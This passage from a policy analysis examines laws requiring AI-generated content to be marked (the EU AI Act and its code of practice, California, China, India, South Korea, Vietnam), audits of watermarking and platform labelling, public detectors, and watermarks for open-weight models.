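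PLMJ describes reliability as the ability to identify correctly what the system generated or manipulated. Delbianco and colleagues report that the code calls for reliability tests across different lengths, subjects and contexts of use. Robustness tests have to cover ordinary processing and deliberate attacks. For text, ordinary processing includes swapping words, inserting or deleting characters, paraphrasing, and translating a passage into another language and back. Interoperability means that different companies' marks and detectors work together.

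The four qualities are required only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the limits of each type of content, the cost of implementation and the generally acknowledged state of the art. This qualifier is in the sentence about quality, not the one that requires marking. A provider can therefore argue that its text watermark need not survive translation, because no existing method reliably does, but it would be harder to argue that it need not mark its images at all.

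The distinction is not always clear for one-word answers. The word "yes" is too short to carry a watermark, yet the Act's basic duty has no exception for short text. The code sensibly exempts very short text from watermarking, but that exemption depends on the Commission's acceptance of the code.

The reference to the state of the art also lets the standard rise without new legislation. If a method that survives paraphrasing becomes widely available at a reasonable cost, a provider that still uses a weaker one may no longer comply. This partly answers the complaint that a mandate freezes technology, but providers bear the risk that an authority will judge their methods out of date.

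The Act exempts systems to the extent that they assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. It also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. The editing exemption clearly covers correcting the spelling in a person's essay, but not writing the essay from a one-line prompt. Translation is harder to classify from the Act's wording alone, because it replaces the words but is meant to preserve the meaning.

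### Older systems and older content

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty for systems that were on the market before 2 August. The stated reason was to let providers adapt without disrupting the market. The extra four months covered only the marking duty, so deployers still had to disclose deepfakes from 2 August.

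The grace period leaves unclear when an update turns an old system into a new one. For high-risk AI systems, a separate category under the Act, the same regulation uses significant changes in design as the test, but its paragraph on marking has no comparable rule. If a chatbot launched in 2024 received a new language model in September 2026, the company could describe it as the same product, while an authority could treat it as a new system that needed marks immediately. The grace period has expired, so the question no longer affects present output, but it could still matter in a dispute about content from those four months.

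Companies don't have to retroactively mark content generated and made available before 2 August, according to the European Commission's Q&A *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*. Unmarked AI images from earlier years will therefore continue to circulate lawfully. Even if every company complies from now on, a missing mark on a picture of unknown age is weak evidence that a camera took it.

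### The guidelines and source code

The European Commission approved the content of its guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before the duty began. According to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, which had to wait for the translations. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated in November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. Companies could plan around the English text in July, but they had little time to change their systems.

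The guidelines give the Commission's interpretation of the Act but do not change it. The part on source code matters most to the programmers who complained about Claude's watermark. The law firm William Fry, apparently commenting on the May draft, explains that the guidelines treat source code as a technical output, not as content for people that could mislead them. Code therefore falls outside Article 50(2). The firm thinks the exclusion probably covers comments inside the code, but not separate documentation or explanations that the same system writes. It considers the exact boundary uncertain.

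The public loses little when code is excluded, since a watermark in code is hardly detectable anyway. But coding assistants often mix explanation and code in one answer, so a provider that wants to mark only what the law covers has to switch the watermark on and off within that answer. Marking everything is simpler, but it puts a watermark the law does not require in customers' code.

Delbianco and colleagues list other matters that the guidelines clarify, including exclusions for output meant only for other machines, certain output used only in closed industrial or product-development environments, and narrowly defined business settings. A mark doesn't protect anyone from deception if no one outside will see the output. But these exclusions depend on where the output ends up, which the provider may not control. For example, someone could post a computer-generated picture of a prototype online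 as a photograph of a finished product. A provider relying on such an exclusion therefore needs some assurance that the customer will keep the output internal.

### How the code of practice works

Companies that sign the code have to follow every measure that uses the word "will", but measures that use "encouraged" or "may" are optional. The European Commission's text requires at least two layers of marking for images, audio, video and "containerised" text (text in a file format that can carry metadata). One layer is signed metadata recording whether AI generated or manipulated the content, with a time stamp if the system has that information, and the other is an imperceptible watermark.

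The two-layer rule exists because neither method alone meets all four criteria. For images, it mostly requires other signatories to do what OpenAI was already doing before the duty began. Free-form text needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata. One layer is also enough for some physical products that generate content in a closed environment, mainly for instruction, if technical measures keep the output there.

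For free-form text, the duty to watermark applies above 200 tokens. The code says detection may be less reliable at that length than in very long text. Companies split text into tokens differently, so the same passage could fall below the threshold for one model, at 190 tokens, and above it for another, at 210. A user can also request a long article in short pieces, each below the threshold. A provider that watermarks text of every length avoids both problems, although the shortest answers will still contain too little signal to detect.

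The code requires little information inside the mark. It only encourages signatories to name the provider and the system and to list the operations that the AI performed, such as removing an object from a picture. A record that identifies an image as AI-generated without naming the company could satisfy the code. Such a record protects business information and is enough for a platform that only wants to show an "AI" label, but it is less helpful to an investigator who wants to know which company to ask about a fake.

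A provider may use another method, even a single technique, if it can prove to the authorities that the method performs at least as well on all four criteria. The proof should rest on recognised benchmarks. Until these exist, providers can use documented internal tests, which the authorities may review. Most providers will probably copy the two-layer approach instead, because they don't have to prove that it is equivalent. Fingerprinting and logging of output can supplement the required marks but cannot replace them.

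Signatories also promise not to deliberately strip metadata from material that users submit, except for legitimate processing. They must forbid customers to remove metadata marks and may not sell or promote tools for circumventing marks. For open-source systems, a notice in the documentation is enough. Deployers remain responsible for visible labels and must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest. The code encourages providers to build in an option to add such a label.

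### Detectors and the February deadline

Every signatory must offer a means of detecting each kind of mark it applies. It can distribute software, run an online service, or publish a specification that others can build on. It can also rely on another company's detector. If the public may encounter the content, they must have access to the detector. Use is generally free. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if its detector is expensive to run, but it may not charge authorities, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools or civil society groups.

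Detectors for free-form text are the main exception to public access. A signatory may restrict them to verified experts with a legitimate need, because the results can be misleading. Anthropic's private preview fits this exception. The restriction must end when more reliable detectors become the state of the art. Until then, a student accused of using AI may depend on the university or the provider to run the check.

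Other rules make a detection result easier to use as evidence. The result must show whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or something else, where technically feasible. Users can ask for a signed copy of the result containing a hash of the content they submitted, the time and an identifier of the detector. This lets others confirm later which file the user checked. The service must delete the file itself immediately after the check. A provider that replaces its detector must make sure the new one can read old marks, and one that closes down must hand its detector to the authorities.

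According to Delbianco and colleagues, signatories must also make watermark detection interoperable by 2 February 2027. A shared system could then query every company's detector at once, which would make detection far more useful to newsrooms and platforms. However, the common European standards were still in draft two months before the deadline.

A shared search also needs stricter error rates. Suppose a newspaper checks a real photograph against 50 detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one reports a watermark is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. At a rate of 1% each, it is nearly 40%. A rate that is acceptable for a company's own detector may therefore be too high for a shared search. The standards need to limit the combined false-positive rate as well as each company's.

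### What signing gives a company

The Commission judged the code adequate on 8 July 2026, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day. According to the guidelines, as quoted by Delbianco and colleagues, the code is "the only Union-wide recognised practical framework for demonstrating compliance".

Signing still does not guarantee that a company complies. In EU product law, authorities presume that a product meets the law if the company follows certain official standards, which is called a presumption of conformity. The EU's amending regulation explicitly excludes the codes of practice from this presumption. It also removed the Commission's power to approve the marking code through a binding act. The Commission can still issue its own common rules if it finds a code inadequate, so industry had a reason to agree to a code that the Commission would accept.

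A company that doesn't sign the code must justify its own measures, and the European Commission warns that this may involve a gap analysis comparing them with the measures in the code. Authorities may also send it more requests for information or access. A company that signs must accept a whole section, so it cannot omit a single commitment it dislikes. It can withdraw later but then loses the benefits of signing.

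These consequences are fairly mild for a large company with a legal department and a good marking system. A small company has more to gain from a ready-made method, because it would otherwise have to write its own technical justification. The code also affects companies that reject it, because the authorities will compare their approach against it.

The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, will supervise most of the well-known chatbots. The amending regulation gives it sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. The Office also supervises AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for many smaller providers that build on another company's model, and these providers benefit most from an approach that every country recognises.

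### Who has signed, and who is missing

Of the 266 organisations on the European Commission's November list, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. The total was about 190 at the end of July, so companies kept joining after the duty began. Roughly half of the July signatories were small or recent companies.

Amazon, Apple, Adobe and xAI have not signed the providers' section, nor have the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. The section also lacks signatures from several specialists in the media where convincing fakes do the most obvious harm: the image-generator companies Midjourney and Stability AI, the voice company ElevenLabs and the video company Runway. Seven companies promised to mark images and audio in the White House commitments of 2023, and two of them, Amazon and Inflection, have not signed.

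A company that is not on the list may still mark its content. Amazon was already using imperceptible watermarks in 2025, and Adobe helped found C2PA. The Claude customer who planned to move to Grok was choosing a provider that is outside the code but still subject to the law.

The number of signatories is also a poor measure of coverage, because a translation company such as EasyTranslate counts as much as OpenAI. A better measure would be the share of AI-generated content that comes from signatories, broken down by medium. Researchers can at least use the list to see which providers have accepted the code's specific commitments and which they need to assess by other criteria.

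### California's hidden disclosure

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. A second law, AB 853, postponed its start from January to August 2026 and added duties that start later for platforms, model hosts and camera makers. The CalMatters copy of the newest amendment, SB 1000, gives a start date of 2 August, but the office of the senator who wrote the law announced 1 August. SB 1000 took effect on 30 September, the day it became law.

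Since SB 1000 removed the threshold of a million monthly users, the statute covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. As far as technically feasible, a provider must put a hidden disclosure in every image, video or audio recording that its system creates or alters. The disclosure must convey:

- the name of the provider
- the name and version of the system
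- the time and date of creation or alteration
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created or altered the content.

From 2029 it must also indicate whether the system is mainly an assistive technology for people with disabilities. Such systems are exempt until then. The statute never applies to products that provide only video games without user-generated content.

These contents go well beyond the minimum in the EU code, where naming the provider is optional. They also affect the choice of method, because Google's 136-bit watermark has room for only 17 ordinary characters, too few for all of these facts in plain text. The statute lets the provider use a link to a permanent web page instead. A watermark could carry a short identifier that leads to the full record, although whether the identifier counts as a "link" may need clarification.

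California's statute requires the disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with" and to work with widely recognised industry standards. It doesn't prescribe a watermark or metadata. A watermark comes closer to meeting the permanence requirement, and C2PA metadata comes closer to meeting the standards requirement, so a careful provider will probably use both, as the EU code requires for images. A company selling in both California and the EU could put the facts California requires in the signed metadata and use the same watermark everywhere.

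California's duty is softer than the EU's in one respect. Its feasibility clause applies to whether a provider must include a disclosure at all, while the EU's applies to how well the mark must perform. A Californian provider could therefore argue that an unusual kind of content needs no disclosure because it cannot carry a compliant one. That argument would be hard to sustain for ordinary pictures and recordings, because other companies already mark them.

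California's statute lists the minor edits that need no disclosure, including cropping, resizing, converting a file, removing noise and changing the brightness, contrast or colour. An AI tool must therefore mark a photograph if it deletes a stranger from the background, but not if it only brightens the picture. Companies can apply this list more easily than the EU's less precise test of substantial alteration. But some of the listed edits can mislead, since cropping a crowd out of a picture may change what it appears to show.

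Each provider must also offer a free verification tool or direct users to a compatible one run by someone else. The tool must accept an uploaded file or a web address and report what it finds about the content's origin. It must also work through a programming interface, so that a newsroom can check files without visiting the provider's website. It generally may not reveal personal information. The tool must be open to the public, but a provider may set reasonable limits on access to protect its system or prevent misuse.

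SB 1000 also removed the duty to offer users a visible label. A pending lawsuit cannot continue if the amended law permits what the company did, so a suit filed in August over a provider's failure to offer the label that month must end. Breaches that remain unlawful carry a penalty of $5,000 per day.

California's law does not require providers to mark text or offer a tool for verifying it. Its definition of a provider, read literally, still covers a company whose chatbot only writes prose, but that company has nothing to mark. Excluding text avoids the weak detection rates and false accusations that make text watermarks controversial. It also means that machine-written reviews, news articles and personal messages need not carry a mark, though a provider may add one for another reason, as Anthropic does because of the EU law.

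### China's visible and hidden labels

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have applied since 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with three other agencies. A compulsory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the technical details. The measures and the standard cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and require both a visible label and a hidden one.

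A provider must add the visible label where its service could confuse or mislead the public, for example when it imitates human writing, clones a voice or swaps a face. On an image, the lettering's height must be at least 5% of the shortest side. For audio, the label can be a spoken notice or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. Files that users download or export must also carry the label.

Under China's measures, the hidden label goes in the file's metadata. It identifies the content as synthetic and includes the provider's name or code and a reference number for the item. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them, so China relies on metadata, the kind of mark that a screenshot removes most easily. Text copied from a chat window keeps at most its visible label, which the user can easily delete.

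Platforms must also check the metadata of uploaded files for the hidden label. If the label is present, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it is missing but the uploader declares the use of AI, the platform describes the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration, but the platform finds other traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI-generated content. The platform also adds its own details to the metadata.

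A duty on providers cannot prevent a file from losing its first mark, but under this arrangement the file can still get a notice afterwards. Viewers also get a rough indication of how strong the evidence is that the file is AI-generated. The "suspected" notice is the most likely to be wrong, since a platform looking for traces of AI may flag a real photograph. A false notice could harm the photographer more than having no label would.

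Users must also declare AI-generated content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label, or provide tools for doing so. A provider may give a user a copy without the visible label on request, but it must first make the user's own labelling duty clear and then keep a record for at least six months. This exception suits a film studio that doesn't want lettering across its footage. It also lets someone who intends to deceive obtain a picture with no visible label, although the metadata remains until somebody strips it, and the provider's record may help to identify that user.

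### India, South Korea and Vietnam

India's amended rules for online intermediaries took effect on 20 February 2026. Services that let people create realistic synthetic audio, images or video must add a prominent label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata or another provenance mark with a unique identifier. Large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026 and also covers generated text. Companies that offer generative AI must indicate that its output is AI-made, and realistic fakes need a notice people can clearly recognise. For other output, a machine-readable mark can be enough if the company also informs the user. The government promised at least a year without fines. Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March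 2026, is closest to the EU model. Providers must put machine-readable marks in audio, images and video, and deployers must disclose content that could mislead people. The law leaves the format to government rules and gives older systems at least a year to comply.

| Jurisdiction | Who must mark | Media | Mark required | Detector required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers; deployers disclose deepfakes and some published text | Text, images, audio, video | A machine-readable mark; the code requires signed metadata and a watermark, or a watermark alone for free-form text above 200 tokens | Output must be detectable; the code requires a free detector, with restricted access allowed for free-form text |
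| California | Providers of publicly accessible systems | Images, audio, video | A hidden disclosure naming the provider, system, time and identifier | Yes, free and generally public; a third party's tool is enough |
| China | Providers; platforms and uploaders have further duties | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | A visible label where content could mislead, and a hidden label in file metadata | No public detector, but platforms must check uploads |
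| India | Services that let users create synthetic content; large social platforms label uploads | Realistic images, audio, video | A prominent label, and metadata or another provenance mark where feasible | No public detector, but large social platforms must check uploaders' declarations |
| South Korea | Companies offering generative AI products or services | Text, images, audio, video | A notice or a machine-readable mark; a clear notice for realistic fakes | No |
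| Vietnam | Providers; deployers disclose misleading content | Images, audio, video | A machine-readable mark | Not in the statute |

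## What audits found before and after the laws took effect

Most large image generators were marking their output before the EU duty applied, but most small ones were not. In March 2025, about 17 months before the duty began, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig published *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, which tested 50 widely used systems.

The researchers chose ten companies that run their own models, the top 15 tools from a Google search, the top 15 from Apple's App Store, and ten systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Each system made at least two images. One prompt was "A PhD student", and the other asked for a fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, or of a flood in Maastricht if the system refused. The researchers then inspected the metadata, ran the C2PA checker and the two watermark detectors available to them, and searched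 each provider's documentation and public code for mentions of marking.

An audit of 50 systems found a machine-readable mark in images from 19 of them (38%). Five of those 19 marked only some of the images.

| Type of system | Tested | Any mark | Consistent mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company runs its own model | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Built on another company's model through an API | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 |
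| Sold under its own brand, model undisclosed | 15 | 3 | 2 |

Twelve systems used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark, with Gemini using both. Nine (18%) put a visible disclosure on the image, but five of those let users remove it, sometimes for a fee, so four (8%) always showed one. Only two of the ten companies with their own models had a visible disclosure.

Watermarks were often lost when one company built on another's model. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs supplied watermarking code with their open models, yet many services that used those models produced images with no detectable watermark. Rijsbosch and colleagues also ran five popular models directly on Hugging Face and found no detectable watermark in their images. The EU duty falls on whoever provides the finished system, so it applies to the companies that were omitting the watermarks, many of which are small and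 outside the EU.

The 38% is a share of systems, so ChatGPT counts as much as an obscure phone app. The share of AI images with a mark was probably higher. The researchers would also have missed any watermark that a company neither disclosed nor let outsiders detect.

### Why labels go missing

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested whether platforms use the marks in AI-generated content to label it. Over three weeks in the autumn of 2025, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images or videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only content made with its own in-app tool.

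In March 2026, Indicator reported a second test of more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

A label can be missing because the generator added no mark, because the file later lost its mark, or because the platform did not check for it. Indicator attributed some of the failures to Meta's generator, which did not seem to add Content Credentials even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. But IPTC (2026) pointed out that Meta's images were marked in a standard metadata field that gives the type of source. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently did not read that field. Instagram read it but ignored C2PA records, which Google and OpenAI used. Pinterest read both but could not interpret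 Google's more complex C2PA records.

This explains why the two best platforms had the same score, since each could read the marks of two of the three generators. LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta, while Pinterest recognised Meta's and OpenAI's content but not Google's. All three generators were marking their images, so a law that required only some kind of mark would have changed little. Requiring interoperable marks could have helped a great deal, as could IPTC's suggestion that every generator write the information in both formats.

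Users can also remove a mark by accident. Mantzarlis (2025) found in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* that saving an AI-generated video on a laptop before uploading it to another platform was enough to strip the metadata.

David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator the results confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". That is too harsh on the generators, which mostly did mark their files. The criticism applies better to the platforms, which had promised to label AI content but still could not read each other's marks a year or two later.

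### Platforms after August 2026

For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 21 September 2026, seven weeks after the EU duty began. They used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, then uploaded them to four platforms. Fifteen of the files contained machine-readable signals, while the two from Luma had only a visible watermark. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

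The platforms caused most of the failures. Of the 23 missing labels, 18 were missing from files with readable marks, and the other five were missing from Luma's files. Platforms did especially badly with files from Kling, a Chinese generator, labeling only one of seven uploads. The metadata in Kling's files contained a field named "AIGC", which appears to be the hidden label that China requires. If so, the Chinese rule has put marks on content that circulates abroad, but Western platforms seldom act on them.

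| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (images) | 82% |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% |
| YouTube | about half | 63% |
| X | not tested | 41% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |

The two tests used different tools and prompts, and the September percentages rest on only 17 files per platform (eight on YouTube), so small differences are not meaningful. Instagram's rise is too large to dismiss, though, and has a plausible technical cause. In September, Instagram labelled every file from Google and OpenAI, whose C2PA records it had apparently ignored in March.

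The EU marking duty cannot directly explain that change, because it applies to generators, not platforms. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, mentions prominent markings as one way for the largest platforms to reduce serious risks, but that law dates from 2022. Meta may have been preparing for California's platform duties, which start in January 2027, or fixing a fault that journalists had publicised twice.

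Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded the files again. The platforms had stripped most of the original metadata, but signals that Google's and OpenAI's detectors look for were still readable. This supports the EU code's requirement for a watermark as well as metadata. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own label into the file, where another service could find it later.

Labelling was worse for real users' posts. In late August, the same researchers collected 10,722 posts by searching for words such as "war", "storm" and "politician", along with AI-related terms, and examined 500 by hand. Among the 400 posts from searches on risky subjects, they identified 43 deepfakes, and platforms had labelled 14 of them (33%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

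The upload test is an easy one because it uses files straight from a generator. People who post deepfakes may have edited the file, removed its marks or used a tool that adds none, and the test doesn't cover those cases. Many of the posts also predate August, so the 33% figure can't be used to judge the EU duty. The count may miss the most convincing fakes, because the researchers classified a post as AI-made only when they saw clear signs of it. Some of the labels are also easy to miss. On Instagram, only 60% of the AI labels in the full collection were visible without opening the post's description.

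Platforms now apply a larger share of the labels themselves than they did in earlier audits. An August 2025 audit of automated AI accounts on TikTok, summarised by Rijsbosch and colleagues, found that creators had labelled about 30% of the posts and TikTok about 1%. A year later, creators had applied only about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok. The samples differ, but such a shift would be expected if more files arrive with marks and platforms read more of them.

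### Can the public check for marks?

On 12 August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS published a census of public detectors. They chose 13 companies whose traffic exceeded a million monthly users, the threshold in California's law at the time. The list included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney, the voice company ElevenLabs, the music generator Suno and two makers of AI avatars. They left out Anthropic, which does not generate photorealistic images or video.

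Seven of the 13 companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Only one of the six available detectors recognised all the images made by its own company's tool. Indicator writes in its summary that it "fooled" the others, which suggests that it altered some of the images first. The result shows that failures were common across companies but not how often each detector failed, because a detector that missed one image counts the same as one that missed half.

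The seven companies have not necessarily broken the law, because the EU's grace period was still running and a company that signs the code may rely on another company's detector. But the census shows that several large companies were not ready on the day the California law took effect, two years after the state passed it.

Other tests found similar weaknesses. EBU (2026), the European Broadcasting Union's review of detectors, describes a July Reuters analysis in which Meta's tool failed to identify some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. The broadcasters also saw Google's detector miss a photograph of a screen showing a Google image. OpenAI's tool accepted still images and audio but not video.

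None of these tests covers the period since 2 December, when the EU duty reached older systems. In the first news from that day, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule* that large companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had written a passage. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who used to work at OpenAI, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. The public lacks them partly because the code's drafters chose to let companies restrict text detectors to verified experts.

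### China's longer record

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, are the longest-running test of a broad mandate. The published figures are mostly counts of enforcement actions. MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) reports that regulators ordered a batch of apps to make corrections and removed or closed others. Li's *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the internet regulator had ordered platforms to remove more than 13,000 accounts and 543,000 items over missing labels. In April, the regulator found that three ByteDance services had not effectively implemented the required labels, according to Reuters' *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026).

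Such counts don't show the compliance rate, because more removals could mean that more people are breaking the rule or that officials are looking harder. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Qian, 2026) also compares the 960,000 problematic items that one campaign cleared in two months, not all of them AI-made, with the more than 130 million videos uploaded to the Chinese internet every day.

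Qian's own evidence is qualitative. Ten months into the mandate, AI services were labelling their output, but unlabelled videos that were clearly AI-generated were still easy to find on WeChat's video channels and the social network Rednote. Platforms also flagged human work as AI-made, which led some artists to livestream themselves drawing. China's compulsory standard specifies the labels in detail but sets no accuracy level for platforms' detection, so platforms can claim to check for unlabelled content whether they catch 20% of it or 90%.

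ByteDance's Chinese image and video service, Dreamina, puts a visible watermark on free users' output and sells a version without one. Its overseas service, Seedance 2.0, adds no visible watermark by default. The products and their customers differ, but the contrast suggests that Chinese law affects ByteDance's defaults.

### How much of the change is due to the law?

ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Runway and Adobe's Firefly appear in both the 2025 study and the September 2026 upload test, which is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison of the same companies. All five already had machine-readable marks in 2025. By September 2026, ChatGPT and Runway had added SynthID to their images, and Gemini and Grok had added signed C2PA records. The comparison shows better marking by companies that already marked their output.

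The audits described here don't show why watermarking improved. All of them took place after August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force with its deadlines already set. A company that added a watermark in 2025 may have done so because of the law, the industry pledges, or cheaper technology. If the law was the reason, the 2025 figures already include part of its effect, and using them as a baseline would understate that effect.

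The newer audits also concentrate on popular tools. The biggest gap in 2025 was among the 40 systems outside the group of companies with their own models, where only 11 had any mark. A mandate could add most to voluntary marking there, but neither the census nor the September upload test was designed to measure this gap. The most useful next audit would be to repeat the 2025 test on the same 50 systems, which anyone could do because Rijsbosch and colleagues published their detection tool and archived their images.

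Even then, a rise from 11 to 30 marked systems might have happened without a law. Estimating the law's effect requires a comparison group. The standard method, which economists call difference-in-differences, takes the change in marking among providers that a law covers and subtracts the change among similar providers that it does not cover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that marking rises from 40% to 80% among covered providers and from 30% to 50% among the others. The law's estimated effect is the 40-point rise minus the 20-point rise, or 20 percentage points. The method assumes that, without the law, marking would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

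A law's effect is easier to measure when the law starts at different times in different places. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used a staggered start to study Change.org's AI writing tool, which reached the United States, Great Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. Marking laws also start at different times. According to Gonzalez, writing for Compliance Week, Washington state plans requirements similar to California's from January, with Oregon and New York expected to follow. But a provider that marks its output for one state will usually mark it for all of them, which makes the unregulated states a poor comparison group. Similarly, Anthropic's text watermark applies worldwide because of an EU law, so a comparison between Claude users in Europe and America would find no effect.

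OpenAI's text watermark is a better case because it is on by default only in the EU. Researchers could send the same prompts from accounts inside and outside the EU and compare detection rates. They would learn how the law affects one company's text, but not how it affects smaller providers or images.

The EU's grace period also allowed a comparison between systems launched shortly before 2 August and similar ones launched shortly after. Anyone who saved files from both groups in the autumn can still test them. Some companies may have rushed a launch to gain the extra months, which could bias the comparison.

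In any comparison, researchers should test each file as it leaves the generator, after ordinary edits, and after a platform has processed it. They should also upload real photographs, because the three upload tests used only AI-made files, and a platform that put an AI label on every post would have scored 100%.

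## Content that a duty on AI providers does not reach

The audits mostly tested popular AI tools, but people who want to deceive others can choose a tool that adds no mark. Critics of a mandate consider this a fatal objection. Anyone can download a capable image, voice or language model for free and run it on a private computer. One good unmarked model is enough for every forger because anyone can copy it, so high compliance among providers barely limits the supply of unmarked tools. The law would then mark harmless content, such as party invitations and product photos, but miss deceptive content such as a faked confession. It might even help forgers if viewers who know that marking is compulsory assume an unmarked recording is genuine.

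Supporters can concede most of this and still want a baseline duty. They expect it to cover most AI content and casual misuse, such as a fake made with an ordinary phone app. It can also help people who come across a fake later. In July 2024, for example, Elon Musk shared a video with an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice and said only two days later that it was satire. If the voice-cloning tool had added a mark, the platform could have labelled the video during those two days.

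Some casual users will switch to an unmarked tool once they hear about the marks. Suppose that half of casual users' fakes carry marks today and that a mandate raises the share to 95% for those who don't switch. The number of marked fakes still rises unless more than 47% of casual users switch. The size of the increase depends on what share of all fakes casual users make. If they make 60 of every 100 fakes and none of them switch, the number of marked fakes rises from 30 to 57. If they make only 10, it rises from 5 to about 10.

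### Which tools deceivers use

There are examples of the tools deceivers use, but no good measurements. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, open-source models made sexual deepfakes cheaper and easier to produce. Developers used these models to build websites and phone apps that turn photographs of real, clothed people into realistic nudes. People visited such sites more than 200 million times in the first half of 2024, according to a California lawsuit that the committee cites. The committee also describes a fake audio recording of a Slovak candidate boasting about election rigging, which spread days before the 2023 vote, but it does not identify the tool used to make it.

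Nude-image apps don't fit either side's argument well. Their users are often schoolchildren, who are among the most casual misusers, but their operators have deliberately built a business on abuse. A marking duty formally covers these operators because they offer a finished AI system to the public, but an operator that ignores laws against sexual deepfakes is unlikely to obey a marking law. Removing the image would also help the victim more than marking it.

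It is unknown what share of political fakes and scams comes from mainstream tools. Platforms and police could estimate it by running the available detectors on confirmed fakes and publishing the results by type of harm. A low share would be hard to interpret, since the marks may have been lost before testing, but a high share would largely answer the objection that a duty on providers misses this content.

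### Who is the provider of an open-weight model?

Suppose a laboratory publishes the weights of an image model, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A hobbyist retrains it to draw portraits and uploads the new version. A company builds a phone app on that version, and a customer uses the app to make a picture.

In the EU, the duty falls on the app company. Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) explain that Article 50 applies to AI systems, not to models alone. A model becomes part of a system when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. The laboratory and the hobbyist therefore have no marking duty under Article 50 unless they offer a system themselves. An open-source licence does not exempt a system, but private users have no duties. If the customer instead runs the downloaded model at home, it seems nobody has to mark the picture.

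Model-sharing sites are harder to classify. At the time of the study, Hugging Face let visitors type a prompt on a model's page and get an image back. It supplied the interface, while the model's owner controlled the model and settings. Rijsbosch and colleagues thought Hugging Face could count as the provider in some of these cases, but did not consider this obvious.

California's definition is broader because it covers anyone who produces a publicly accessible generative AI system and does not distinguish models from systems. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a developer's commentary from August 2026, concludes that a person who uploads a modified image model to a public site has the same duties as a large company. It estimates that the old threshold of a million monthly users had limited the law to perhaps a dozen companies.

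Whoever runs a model decides what happens to its output. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can add a mark before the user receives the output. *OpenMarkX* (2025) points out that the user of a downloaded model controls the whole process and can leave out a separate marking step. A model's owner who wants the mark to stay has to build it into the weights.

### Marks built into the weights

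Research on watermarks for open models has moved quickly, mainly for text. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested whether these watermarks survive four common changes to a model: storing the weights at lower precision, removing less important weights, merging several models, and training the model further. No method available at the time survived all four, so a user can destroy the watermark unintentionally while adapting a model.

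*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) describes a stronger method. The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a score for every possible token, and OpenStamp adds a fixed set of numbers to that layer. These numbers map the internal state so that passages with similar meanings lie close together, select from several secret lists of tokens based on that mapping, and raise the scores of the tokens on the selected list. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so it tends to select the same lists, and some of the signal survives.

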